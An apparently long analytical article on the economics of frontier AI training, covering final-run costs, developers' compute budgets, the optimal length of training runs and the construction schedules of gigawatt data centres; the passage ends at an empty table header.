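The data behind the trend end in December 2023, but the few later figures fit it reasonably well. The trend gives about $310 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Grok 4's rental price, halved to make it comparable with an amortised cost, is $185 million to $370 million. For Astra, 100,000 Blackwell chips working for 90 to 120 days would provide 540 million to 720 million H100-hours, which would rent for $0.8 billion to $2.2 billion at the same hourly prices. Half of that is $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion, and the trend gives about $860 million for September 2026. The agreement is limited evidence for the trend, since the inputs for Astra come from press reports and newer chips probably cost less per unit of computing than the H100.

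Projecting from compute instead of past costs gives earlier dates. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4x to 5x a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, costs grow 2.7x to 3.4x a year. In a similar calculation for Meyer in 2024, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, divided fourfold growth in compute by a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency and found that costs triple each year. At $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4 cost about $490 million. If costs grow from there at 2.7x to 3.4x a year, the largest run would cost $10 billion in the first half of 2028 or shortly after, and $20 billion between mid-2028 and spring 2029.

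The cost of the final run alone will probably reach $10 billion in 2028 or 2029, and much of that range comes from different ways of counting the cost. The earlier dates depend on compute growing at least fourfold a year, and the Astra figures suggest that growth may already have slowed to that pace or below.

### How much of the budget goes into final runs

Final runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of development spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu calculated the first two shares by estimating the cost of each company's runs with the formula above and dividing it by the company's disclosed spending. Developers pay for a model's compute some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models that came out a quarter later. MiniMax's period ran from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai's from July 2024 to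 June 2025. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, hourly price and any unpublished compute.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose compute the company did not fully disclose. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers services it bought from outside but not the hardware it owns or leases.

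In theory, a developer that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their publications and copy their models' outputs, so its final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate the model. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it also trails the leaders but spends a share of its budget on final runs similar to OpenAI's.

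These shares are far below what Cottier and colleagues had estimated two years earlier. From the records of GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure, they inferred that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, which would make the final run about 45% of the total. Part of the difference is that they counted only the work behind a single model, while a company's research budget also pays for basic research and unsuccessful models. But spending on experiments may also have grown faster than spending on final runs as companies became richer. In 2024 OpenAI had about $5 billion for development compute, more than 50 times the $90 million hardware cost of GPT-4.

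### The companies' compute bills

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about 3x a year, which implies it spent roughly $16 billion to $17 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

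Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing support You's figure. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Over the first nine months, the expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1*. That puts the nine-month total at about $18.8 billion and the third quarter at about $9.8 billion.

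The two companies' bills are not quite comparable. Both sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips that run the models. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips, as Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's bill therefore includes some inference costs that would have been missing from OpenAI's.

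Anthropic spends most of its money making models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half bill, or 66%, paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. The estimate somewhat overstates development compute because it includes staff use of Claude for ordinary office work. Anthropic does not publish a finer breakdown.

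If OpenAI still splits its compute about evenly between customers and research, as it did in 2025, it has about $25 billion for development in 2026. Anthropic would have about $26 billion a year for development at its third-quarter rate, which was two thirds of nearly $10 billion. If final runs take 10% of these amounts, they would cost each company around $2.5 billion a year in total, enough for one run at the top of the range for Astra or two or three smaller ones.

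Development budgets have grown 3x to 4x a year, at least as fast as the price of the largest runs, which has grown 2.4x to 3.4x. At these rates, a developer could keep making record runs at the current pace without spending a larger share of its budget on them, so their price alone would not be a reason to wait longer between runs.

### What a $20 billion run would require

If final training runs take 10% of development compute, a developer that makes one $20 billion final run a year and no others needs $200 billion of development compute a year. In practice that 10% also has to cover smaller models, so the real requirement is higher.

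The developer can reduce the yearly development compute that a $20 billion run requires by making such runs less often or by giving final runs a larger share of the budget. The table shows the amount required in each case.

| Share of development compute in final runs | One run a year | One every two years | One every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
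| 25% | $80 billion | $40 billion | $27 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $13 billion |

With the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic each have now, a $20 billion run is possible only near the bottom right of the table. A developer could make one every two or three years if it put about half of its development compute into it. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so the developer would have to spend less on the run in most years and far more in one. Spending $20 billion in three months is a rate of $80 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire bill for 2026.

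If growth continued at 3x to 4x a year, each company would spend more than $200 billion on development compute in 2028, and its total bill would be at least $300 billion to $400 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts industry-wide AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. Outside investors would have to cover much of the two companies' spending, though Epoch AI argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

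Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts would together cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. If two thirds of that went to development, Anthropic would have about $69 billion a year for it. One $20 billion run a year would take 29% of that budget, a larger share than at any of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If Anthropic kept the share to 10%, it could afford such a run only about once every three years.

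About $70 billion of the commitments Anthropic has signed so far fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If growth continued at 4x a year, the bill for that period would be about $100 billion. It may still reach that level, because the commitments are a minimum and Anthropic also buys capacity at short notice.

A developer that raised the final run's share of its budget from 10% to 50% could make that run five times bigger without spending more, a gain equal to about a year of growth at the historical pace. It could do this only once, because the share can't exceed 100%. It would also have to cut everything else by almost half, including the experiments that show which methods work at scale. At the frontier, where it can't copy anyone else's results, cutting those experiments could easily lead it to waste a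 run costing billions.

Taking chips away from customers would be expensive too. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply of compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion from customers it served with $2.4 billion of compute, almost $7 for every dollar. The customers it would turn away are probably worth less than average, but moving an hour of chip time from them to training would still cost the company much more than renting that hour. A developer could avoid this by renting extra chips for the run, but it would pay a premium. When Anthropic ran short of compute, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. A very large run every few years, on chips rented just for that run, would therefore cost more per FLOP than regular runs on capacity that the developer keeps busy all year.

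### What executives predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", Meyer reports. In April 2024 he said on a podcast that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years, according to Cottier and colleagues.

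Whether these forecasts came true depends on the price.

| Price | Reaches $1 billion | Reaches $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | about the start of 2027 | 2028 to 2029 |
| Final run, at rental prices | 2026, if the Astra figures are right | 2028 |
| Capital cost of the cluster | about 2023 | 2026 |
| One developer's development compute for a year | by 2024 | 2026 |

Counting only the final run, Amodei predicted a cost of $1 billion somewhat too early and $10 billion much too early. OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final runs in 2024. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used slightly less compute than Grok 4, so it probably cost no more than $700 million. Amodei's April 2024 figure of "close to" $1 billion was therefore off by at most a factor of about two or three.

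No run on record came near $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic could not have paid for one, since Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on all its development compute that year. OpenAI's total was probably around $8 billion. Google's spending on its largest runs is unknown, so it could conceivably have done a $10 billion run, but that run would have cost at least 13 times as much as Grok 4. Astra came two years and five months after the second forecast and cost perhaps $1 billion. Amodei expected costs to rise tenfold in a year, when they had been rising 2.4x a year.

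Amodei's forecast of $10 billion by 2026 was about right as a forecast of capital cost, though by that measure his figure of $1 billion in 2024 was too low. This reading is generous, because he was talking about what developers would spend on a run. Someone who remembers only the round number could judge the same forecast either accurate or two to three years too early, depending on which cost they have in mind.

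Forecasts by researchers vary almost as much. In April 2024 Epoch AI projected a median of $140 billion for the hardware cost of the most expensive training run by 2030. Meyer quotes Sevilla calling that "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Two months later, Cottier and colleagues published the 2.4x trend, which gives $14 billion at the start of 2030 and $33 billion at its end. The April projection is higher partly because it has costs tripling every year, which over seven years gives a result almost five times that of 2.4x growth. Its higher starting price accounts for the rest of the difference. Lennart Heim, who then led research on computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out in 2023 that if such growth continued, one run's hardware could in theory cost more than the entire output of the US economy by the mid-2030s. Growth at that rate therefore has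 to stop before then.

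## How long one run can usefully last

A developer that cannot get more chips can still make a run larger by letting it go on longer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Training for 300 days on the same cluster would have roughly tripled the compute, and nothing in the hardware rules out a run of three years. The economic objection is that chips and training methods improve during a run, so a competitor that starts later can finish on the same day with a better model.

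### The argument for a limit

In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues expressed this objection as a formula. They consider a developer that spends a fixed budget on chips at date S and trains on them until a deadline T. If the developer starts later, it gets better chips but has less time to use them.

Suppose computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, so that it multiplies by e^g each year. (Growth of 35% a year means g = ln 1.35, or 0.30.) If a dollar buys computing power H₀ at the outset, the compute that a dollar yields by the deadline is

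F(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Postponing the start by a short time d raises the middle factor by a fraction g × d and lowers the last one by a fraction d / (T − S). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which is true while the time remaining is longer than 1/g. The best length for the run is therefore

L = 1/g

Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the same answer, which depends on neither the budget nor the deadline.

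In 2022 the price-performance of chips was doubling about every 2.5 years, which makes g 0.281 and L about 3.6 years. At that rate, a developer with a deadline at the start of 2030 would do best to buy its chips around the middle of 2026. No developer has come close to a run that long, so the limit doesn't matter in practice.

Better algorithms greatly shorten the longest useful run. A developer mostly commits to a training method at the start, so an improvement that arrives in month four helps only developers who have not yet started. Algorithmic progress therefore adds to g, the growth rate that sets the limit. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a limit of 1.2 years using a measurement from image-recognition systems, which needed 44 times less compute for the same result after seven years. They called this rate of progress their biggest uncertainty and suspected that it was too low.

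Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, repeated the calculation with newer rates. Algorithms now improve about 3x a year and chip price-performance 1.35x, so

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

and L is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from algorithms, whose rate could be anywhere from 2x to 6x a year and which account for almost four fifths of g.

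Effective compute also falls slowly as a run gets shorter or longer than the best length. In the same formula, a run that lasts x times the best length yields x × e^(1−x) of the maximum effective compute. A run of half the best length still gets 82% of the maximum, and a run of twice the best length gets 74%. A developer that trains for 3.5 months instead of 8.6 gives up only about a quarter of the effective compute it could have had for the same money, so a small advantage from releasing earlier is enough to justify the shorter run.

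### Rising budgets and chips added on the way

The basic formula assumes a fixed budget, but budgets have grown. In the 2022 data, the compute used in large runs doubled every 6.3 months. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that, and the rest implies that budgets grew about 2.8x a year. If a developer must buy all its chips on the first day, it has a strong reason to wait for a larger budget, and the longest useful run, assuming no algorithmic progress, falls from 3.6 years to nine months.

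That result holds only if the developer cannot add chips later. Sevilla and colleagues also considered a developer that can pause, save the state of the model and resume on a larger cluster. It can then spend money that arrives in month six on chips that join the run that month. Because it gains nothing by delaying the start until the money arrives, the budget term cancels and the limit returns to 3.6 years.

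In May 2026 they added the case in which chips can join the run but the algorithm stays as it was at the start. Writing g_H for the growth rate of chip price-performance, g_I for budgets and g_S for algorithms, the best length L solves

(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)² × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

This equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically at the 2022 rates gives 10.2 months. Budget growth matters again, this time because most of the chips arrive late in the run, and if the run started early, all of them have to use an old method.

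The table's 2022 column gives results from Sevilla and colleagues. In the last column, only the 8.6 months is from Epoch AI. The other figures come from using the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms in the same equations, assuming budgets still grow 2.8x a year.

| What improves while the developer waits | Chips added during the run | Limit at 2022 rates | Limit at 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 43 months | 40 months |
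| Chips and algorithms | no | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | no | 9.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | no | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Chips and budgets | yes | 43 months | 40 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | yes | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

Emberson and Edelman left budgets out of their main estimate because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. The 2026 case suggests that adding chips is not quite enough. If the method stays fixed, rising budgets still shorten the best run, and Emberson and Edelman's own assumptions imply a length closer to 6.5 months than to 8.6. If budgets grow at the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, the best length is 6.9 months.

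If a developer already owns its cluster and has no prospect of enlarging it, only the algorithms improve while it waits, so its longest useful run is 1/ln 3 of a year, or about 11 months.

The formula leaves out several things that push towards shorter runs. Progress is uncertain, and an investor who can't predict next year's chips should be reluctant to commit money for long. Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 128 servers, its engineers had to find and fix a failure at least every day or two.

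### How long runs have taken

Epoch AI measured how long 38 language models released since 2020 took to train, each among the five largest when it came out. Run length grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. If that continues, run length will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029 because both the trend and the limit are uncertain.

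The record runs don't obviously follow this trend. Counting back from May 2027 at 1.4x a year, a typical run in September 2026 would have lasted almost seven months. GPT-6 Astra reportedly took 90 to 120 days, about half as long and hardly longer than GPT-4 took four years earlier. If the press reports are right, OpenAI's largest runs have stayed at three to four months while their compute grew 60- to 130-fold. If their length grew 1.4x a year from there, it would not reach 8.6 months until the end of 2028 or some time in 2029.

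Developers may have kept runs to three or four months because starting later gains them about as much as training for longer. Suppose a developer could extend a run on its existing cluster from 3.5 months to 8.6, which would give it about 2.5 times the compute. It could instead wait five months, train for 3.5, and release the model at about the same time. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months. If the developer's own cluster grows that fast, it will be about 1.7 times larger after the wait, and algorithms will be about 1.6 times better. Together these gains are worth about 2.6 times the compute, which is about what the longer run would provide, and waiting leaves the chips free for five months of other work.

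### The evidence against the formula

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether developers behave as the formula says. It came out of a 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch AI's researchers and a Harvard student group. The analysis used 95 of the 746 runs in the original data, and excluded the rest mostly because they had no recorded duration.

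The longest of the 95 runs in the data dated from 2019 and lasted six months. That is within every limit the post considers except the strictest, 5.4 months, which applies when chips and algorithms improve, budgets grow, and the developer can't add chips during the run.

The limits therefore mostly held, but the data don't support the explanation behind them. If developers were weighing longer runs against waiting for newer chips, they would usually train on new ones. The average run instead used a chip that was 2.54 years old, which provided roughly half as much computing power per dollar as a new one. The average age was the same for runs longer than 100 hours, and it was three years for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP. Longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year, since their developers had to buy earlier. This pattern appears only in 2016, for which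 the data include four runs.

The post also reports that people around EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models, said they do not think much about delaying a run to get better hardware, because hardware improves in large jumps that are hard to predict. New chips come out every one to two years and most runs are much shorter, so a developer who waits a few weeks usually ends up with the same chip.

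The post finds a strong correlation between the length of a run and its compute per dollar, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that developers could have done better by training longer. The post divides compute by the full purchase price of the chips, so any run looks cheaper per FLOP the longer it lasts. Its minimum run size is also only 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-millionth of Grok 4's compute, so the result is weak evidence about companies that now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. The finding about old chips seems to hold for at least one record run, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a chip that Nvidia had released about two years earlier.

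The most serious objection is that the formula counts the chips' whole price against a single run, although they can be used for other work afterwards. GPT-4's final run used up only about 8% of the value that its cluster still had. A developer that pays only for the time it uses should wait until the last possible moment and then train on an enormous number of chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues had said the same about developers that rent. In practice a developer can't get unlimited chips for a few weeks, and only so many can usefully work on one run at once. The objection implies a shorter ideal run, so it undermines 1/g as a prediction but not as an upper limit. The post expresses more than 95% confidence that the formula does not describe past decisions, but considers its limits plausible. By extrapolating the longest runs, it arrives at a similar limit of about six months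 for runs before 2030.

Sevilla replied that, as he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. He still expected an upper limit of about a year to roughly hold for as long as chips and algorithms improve at their recent pace. He added that run lengths across notable models had grown about 30% a year over the previous decade, which would lengthen large runs from the recent 90 days to about nine months by 2030.

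The two sides disagree more about why runs last as long as they do than about how long they could last. Commercial pressure explains the three-to-four-month length of recent record runs better than the formula does. But the formula is a good reason to doubt that anyone will train a single model for two years, even if a giant cluster makes each run too expensive to repeat often.

### What happens to growth when runs stop getting longer

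Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute of the largest models since 2018 into three sources. Faster chips contributed 1.41x a year, more chips 1.69x, and longer training 1.53x. Longer training supplied about a third of the growth, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up. The number of chips mattered somewhat more among the five largest models at each date than among the ten largest.

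Growth in training compute slows noticeably when runs stop getting longer. If compute has been growing 4.5x a year and longer runs account for 1.4x of that, growth falls to 4.5/1.4, or about 3.2x a year.

| Growth in the compute of the largest runs | Gap for a tenfold step | Gap for a hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5x a year, with runs still lengthening | 18 months | 37 months |
| 3.2x a year, at constant length | 24 months | 47 months |

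A developer would have to wait six months longer for each tenfold step, or settle for a 5.7x step every 18 months. If the change came in May 2027, the largest run of mid-2030 would be a little over a third as large as the old trend implies.

Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if clusters grow faster or if they spread a run over several sites. Capacity at the largest site has been growing 3.3x a year, which is almost exactly enough to support the slower rate if runs stay the same length. OpenAI's own figures suggest the same, though they come from press reports that may be unreliable. Training compute grew 60 to 130 times in the 42 months between GPT-4 and Astra, or 3.2x to 4.0x a year, and longer runs contributed little or nothing to that growth. The slowdown that Epoch AI expects around 2027 may therefore have already happened at OpenAI.

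In that case, a developer that now trains for 3.5 months could get about 2.5 times the compute from the same cluster by extending its run to the limit, but only once. Longer runs would also make the projections for 2030 easier to meet. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 32 million H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days, but only about 11 million to finish in 8.6 months. That is still seven times the capacity of the largest site in November 2026.

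### Why the length of a run is not the gap

Even if a run is limited to 8.6 months, record runs may come less often than that, because developers do a great deal of work before a final run starts. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that before a long and costly pretraining run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A mistake in the method wastes more compute in a longer run, so a developer planning an eight-month run has reason to spend longer on experiments first.

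However, a developer can start one run before the last has finished. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 had completed pretraining and was in reinforcement learning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he also expected its successor, Grok 5, to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". Musk's schedules are often optimistic, but this one is hardly possible unless work on Grok 5 had already begun. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If each needed its own three-month run, the runs would have overlapped, but a developer can also release a new version by training an existing model further.

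Developers can easily overlap runs when each needs only a small part of their chips. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building infrastructure while growth in run size slowed, so they had more compute relative to the size of a run. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Overlapping runs does not add compute, however. A cluster used only for training can give all its chips to one run for four months and then to another for four months, or it can give half its chips to each of two eight-month runs that start four months apart. Either way, it finishes a model every four months, and every model gets the same compute. The only difference is that the second plan's models use older methods by the time they come out. A developer can make runs larger without lengthening the gap between them by taking chips from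 experiments and customers, but only until all its chips are used for training.

Overlap therefore ends when one run needs the whole cluster. Even then the gap need not be long if the developer does nothing else. Record runs of 8.6 months, one straight after another, would each be about 2.3 times larger than the last at growth of 3.2x a year. But the experiments need the same chips. If a run occupies a fraction c of the development chips for a time L, and final runs get a share f of all development compute, the gap is

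gap = c × L / f

For a run that takes all the development chips, so that c is 1, this gives:

| Final runs' share of development compute | Gap with a 3-month run | Gap with a 9-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 90 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 18 months |

The calculation holds the number of chips constant. In a growing cluster, the earlier months contribute less compute to experiments, so the gaps between runs would have to be even longer. At the 10% share that OpenAI devoted to final runs in 2024, a developer could give its entire development cluster to a three-month run only once every two and a half years, and a nine-month run would not be feasible. The length of runs could make them rarer only in this way, and only if runs outgrow the supply of chips and developers refuse to cut back on experiments.

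How soon one run could need all of a developer's development chips depends on how fast its stock of chips grows. If half of OpenAI's chips go to development, Astra used about 30% of those. An Epoch AI analysis of the time it takes to build capacity estimates that OpenAI's stock grows 2.2x a year. If the stock grows at that rate while the chips used in record runs grow 3.2x to 4.5x a year, one run will need all the development chips between early 2028 and late 2029. But OpenAI's spending on compute has recently grown about 3x a year. If its stock grew that fast, it would keep up almost indefinitely with runs growing 3.2x a year, and until 2029 with runs growing 4.5x.

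The limit on length also makes it harder for a developer to save up for one giant run by skipping a generation. Chip time can't be stored, and a single run can use at most about nine months of it before its methods become too old. A developer that waits gets a larger cluster, and how much larger depends on how quickly builders can bring new sites into service.

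## How gigawatt sites come into service, and what that does to the timing of runs

In June 2026 xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis. Less than two years earlier, the largest site in the world had 100,000. Such capacity comes into service in blocks, because chips can't run until their building, cooling and electricity are ready. A developer that wants a new site for a record-size training run has to schedule the run around the site's construction.

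### How a site gets built

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that power mostly decides where companies build. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so companies in a hurry bring their own generators. xAI switched on Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Eight months later, the site was getting only 150 megawatts from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150, according to Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

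Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images, permits and company filings. Cooling equipment stands outdoors, so analysts can count it and estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing next to an existing building to February 2025. By September xAI had installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. The first 110,000 chips started running in October, giving the site 278,000 H100-equivalents. A second cluster of 110,000 chips raised the total to 556,000 by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips raised it to 1,112,000 by mid-June. Another block in November raised it to 1,475,000, and Epoch AI expects 1,824,000 in February 2027, when xAI should finish the third building.

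Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if the cooling or power supply is not yet in place. Builders often repeat one design across a campus, so each building adds a similar amount of capacity. At Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows capacity rising from 509,000 H100-equivalents to 764,000 and then 1,019,000 in the autumn of 2026. Each increase came from 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips.

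The size of a block also depends on the generation of chips. The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* imply about 2,400 per megawatt for the nine buildings that Microsoft plans to add by 2028. A builder that waits for newer chips can therefore get about twice as much compute from the same amount of electricity.

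### The forecast that longer projects will slow growth

Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in September 2025 that growth in computing capacity would soon slow because projects were taking longer to get from planning to the release of a model. Investors prefer to commit money in stages and see the returns from one stage before paying for the next. They can't judge those returns until the stage has produced a working model, and bigger stages run into obstacles that take longer to remove.

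| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
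| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

At the midpoint of each range, lead time rises by a little over a year for every tenfold increase in investment, which Edelman and Ho round to a year. The chip-factory rows have the least evidence, since no developer has yet spent $300 billion on chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, and a $300 billion order might require tens or hundreds of millions. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, largely because ASML, the main equipment supplier, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. A new factory in the United States takes roughly two and a half to three years to build, plus time for permits.

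OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote, and they estimated that this amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years, not five. Edelman and Ho say that the delays accumulate, so most of the difference must come from each stage holding up the ones after it. As a result, a developer's compute would grow by an average of a little under 1.6x a year instead of 2.2x, and a tenfold increase would take about five years instead of three.

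The forecast is for a developer's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave training runs a larger share of their chips. After that, its growth would have to slow as well.

Edelman and Ho have several doubts about their own argument. Investors might find ways to judge a model's economic value before its release, which would let them commit to the next stage earlier. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when a site of its size typically took one to two years. A government determined to win a race could spend heavily to save time. They also say lead time might grow by four months per tenfold step instead of eight, although their main argument uses a full year. They are confident only about the direction of the effect.

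### What has happened since

The fastest builders have finished construction sooner than the table suggests. xAI took less than 16 months to go from clearing land at Colossus 2 to having a site worth about $36 billion, while the table allows two to three years for $10 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large American sites to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, including cooling.

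The expected date for Edelman and Ho's main example of a slow project, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, has also moved earlier. They expected the site to come online with more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects 1.6 gigawatts of IT power there in January 2028, three years after Meta began clearing the land.

These build times understate lead time as Edelman and Ho define it. Epoch AI counts from land clearing, by which point a company has chosen a site and may also have negotiated for power, applied for permits and ordered equipment. Once the site is built, the developer still has to train and release a model. A site that takes two years to build could easily have a lead time of three years.

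Builders have also missed their dates, usually by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. Its later capacity estimates, with its usual allowance for cooling, allow a check:

| Site | Forecast for one gigawatt | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | about March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | by mid-June |
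| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | not by late November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | not by late November |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | about the start of November |

The dates are accurate to within about three months, so a single delay in the table means little, but a delay in all five cases is probably not chance.

Projects due later have slipped by more. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin by September 2027. Microsoft then redesigned the site, and Epoch AI now assumes that the last nine buildings will open together in May 2028. At Goodnight, a Texas site that probably belongs to Google, Epoch AI's June 2026 data showed the first building opening that month. A month later, Epoch AI's *Goodnight* listed the opening as December.

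Plans that have not reached construction are much less reliable. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that builders will complete half of all proposed data centres above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so that only a quarter of the planned capacity comes into use. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so cutting its projections by three quarters would be far too pessimistic.

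Spending has also grown faster than the forecast's starting rate of 2.2x, with OpenAI's compute bill growing about 3x a year and Anthropic's about 4x. At 3x a year from $15 billion, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in mid-2029. This is evidence against the starting rate but weaker evidence about the slowdown itself, because the sites that opened in 2026 came out of decisions made in 2024 and 2025, when the sums were smaller. The largest delays in the forecast come from chip factories, and a factory that takes four to five years to build must have broken ground by about 2026 to supply chips in 2030. Edelman and Ho's date of 2035 now looks too late, but the evidence from data centres can't show whether chip production will cause a slowdown around the end of the decade.

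### Record sites from 2024 to 2028

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in mid-2026. The increase came in eight steps, about one every three months, and most were between 1.1x and 1.5x. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every 10 months and its compute every 7, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute has grown faster because chips have come to do more work per watt.

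When Epoch AI published the series in June 2026, it expected no site to break Colossus 2's record of 1.1 million until October 2027, when Goodnight would reach 2.0 million. Two much larger sites would follow soon after, Cedar Rapids in Iowa with 3.5 million in November and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. A developer that used each record site for a record run would have nothing bigger to use for 15 months, but would soon afterwards have more than three times as much capacity.

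Much of the pause has disappeared in later data. Colossus 2 kept growing, and in October Epoch AI raised its projection for Hyperion to 4.1 million. It cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to 2.3 million because it now expects a mixture of current and next-generation chips there. The table shows the updated series and the compute of a 100-day run on the whole site at 30% utilisation. The last column is for a run that uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

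| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP, 8-bit | FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
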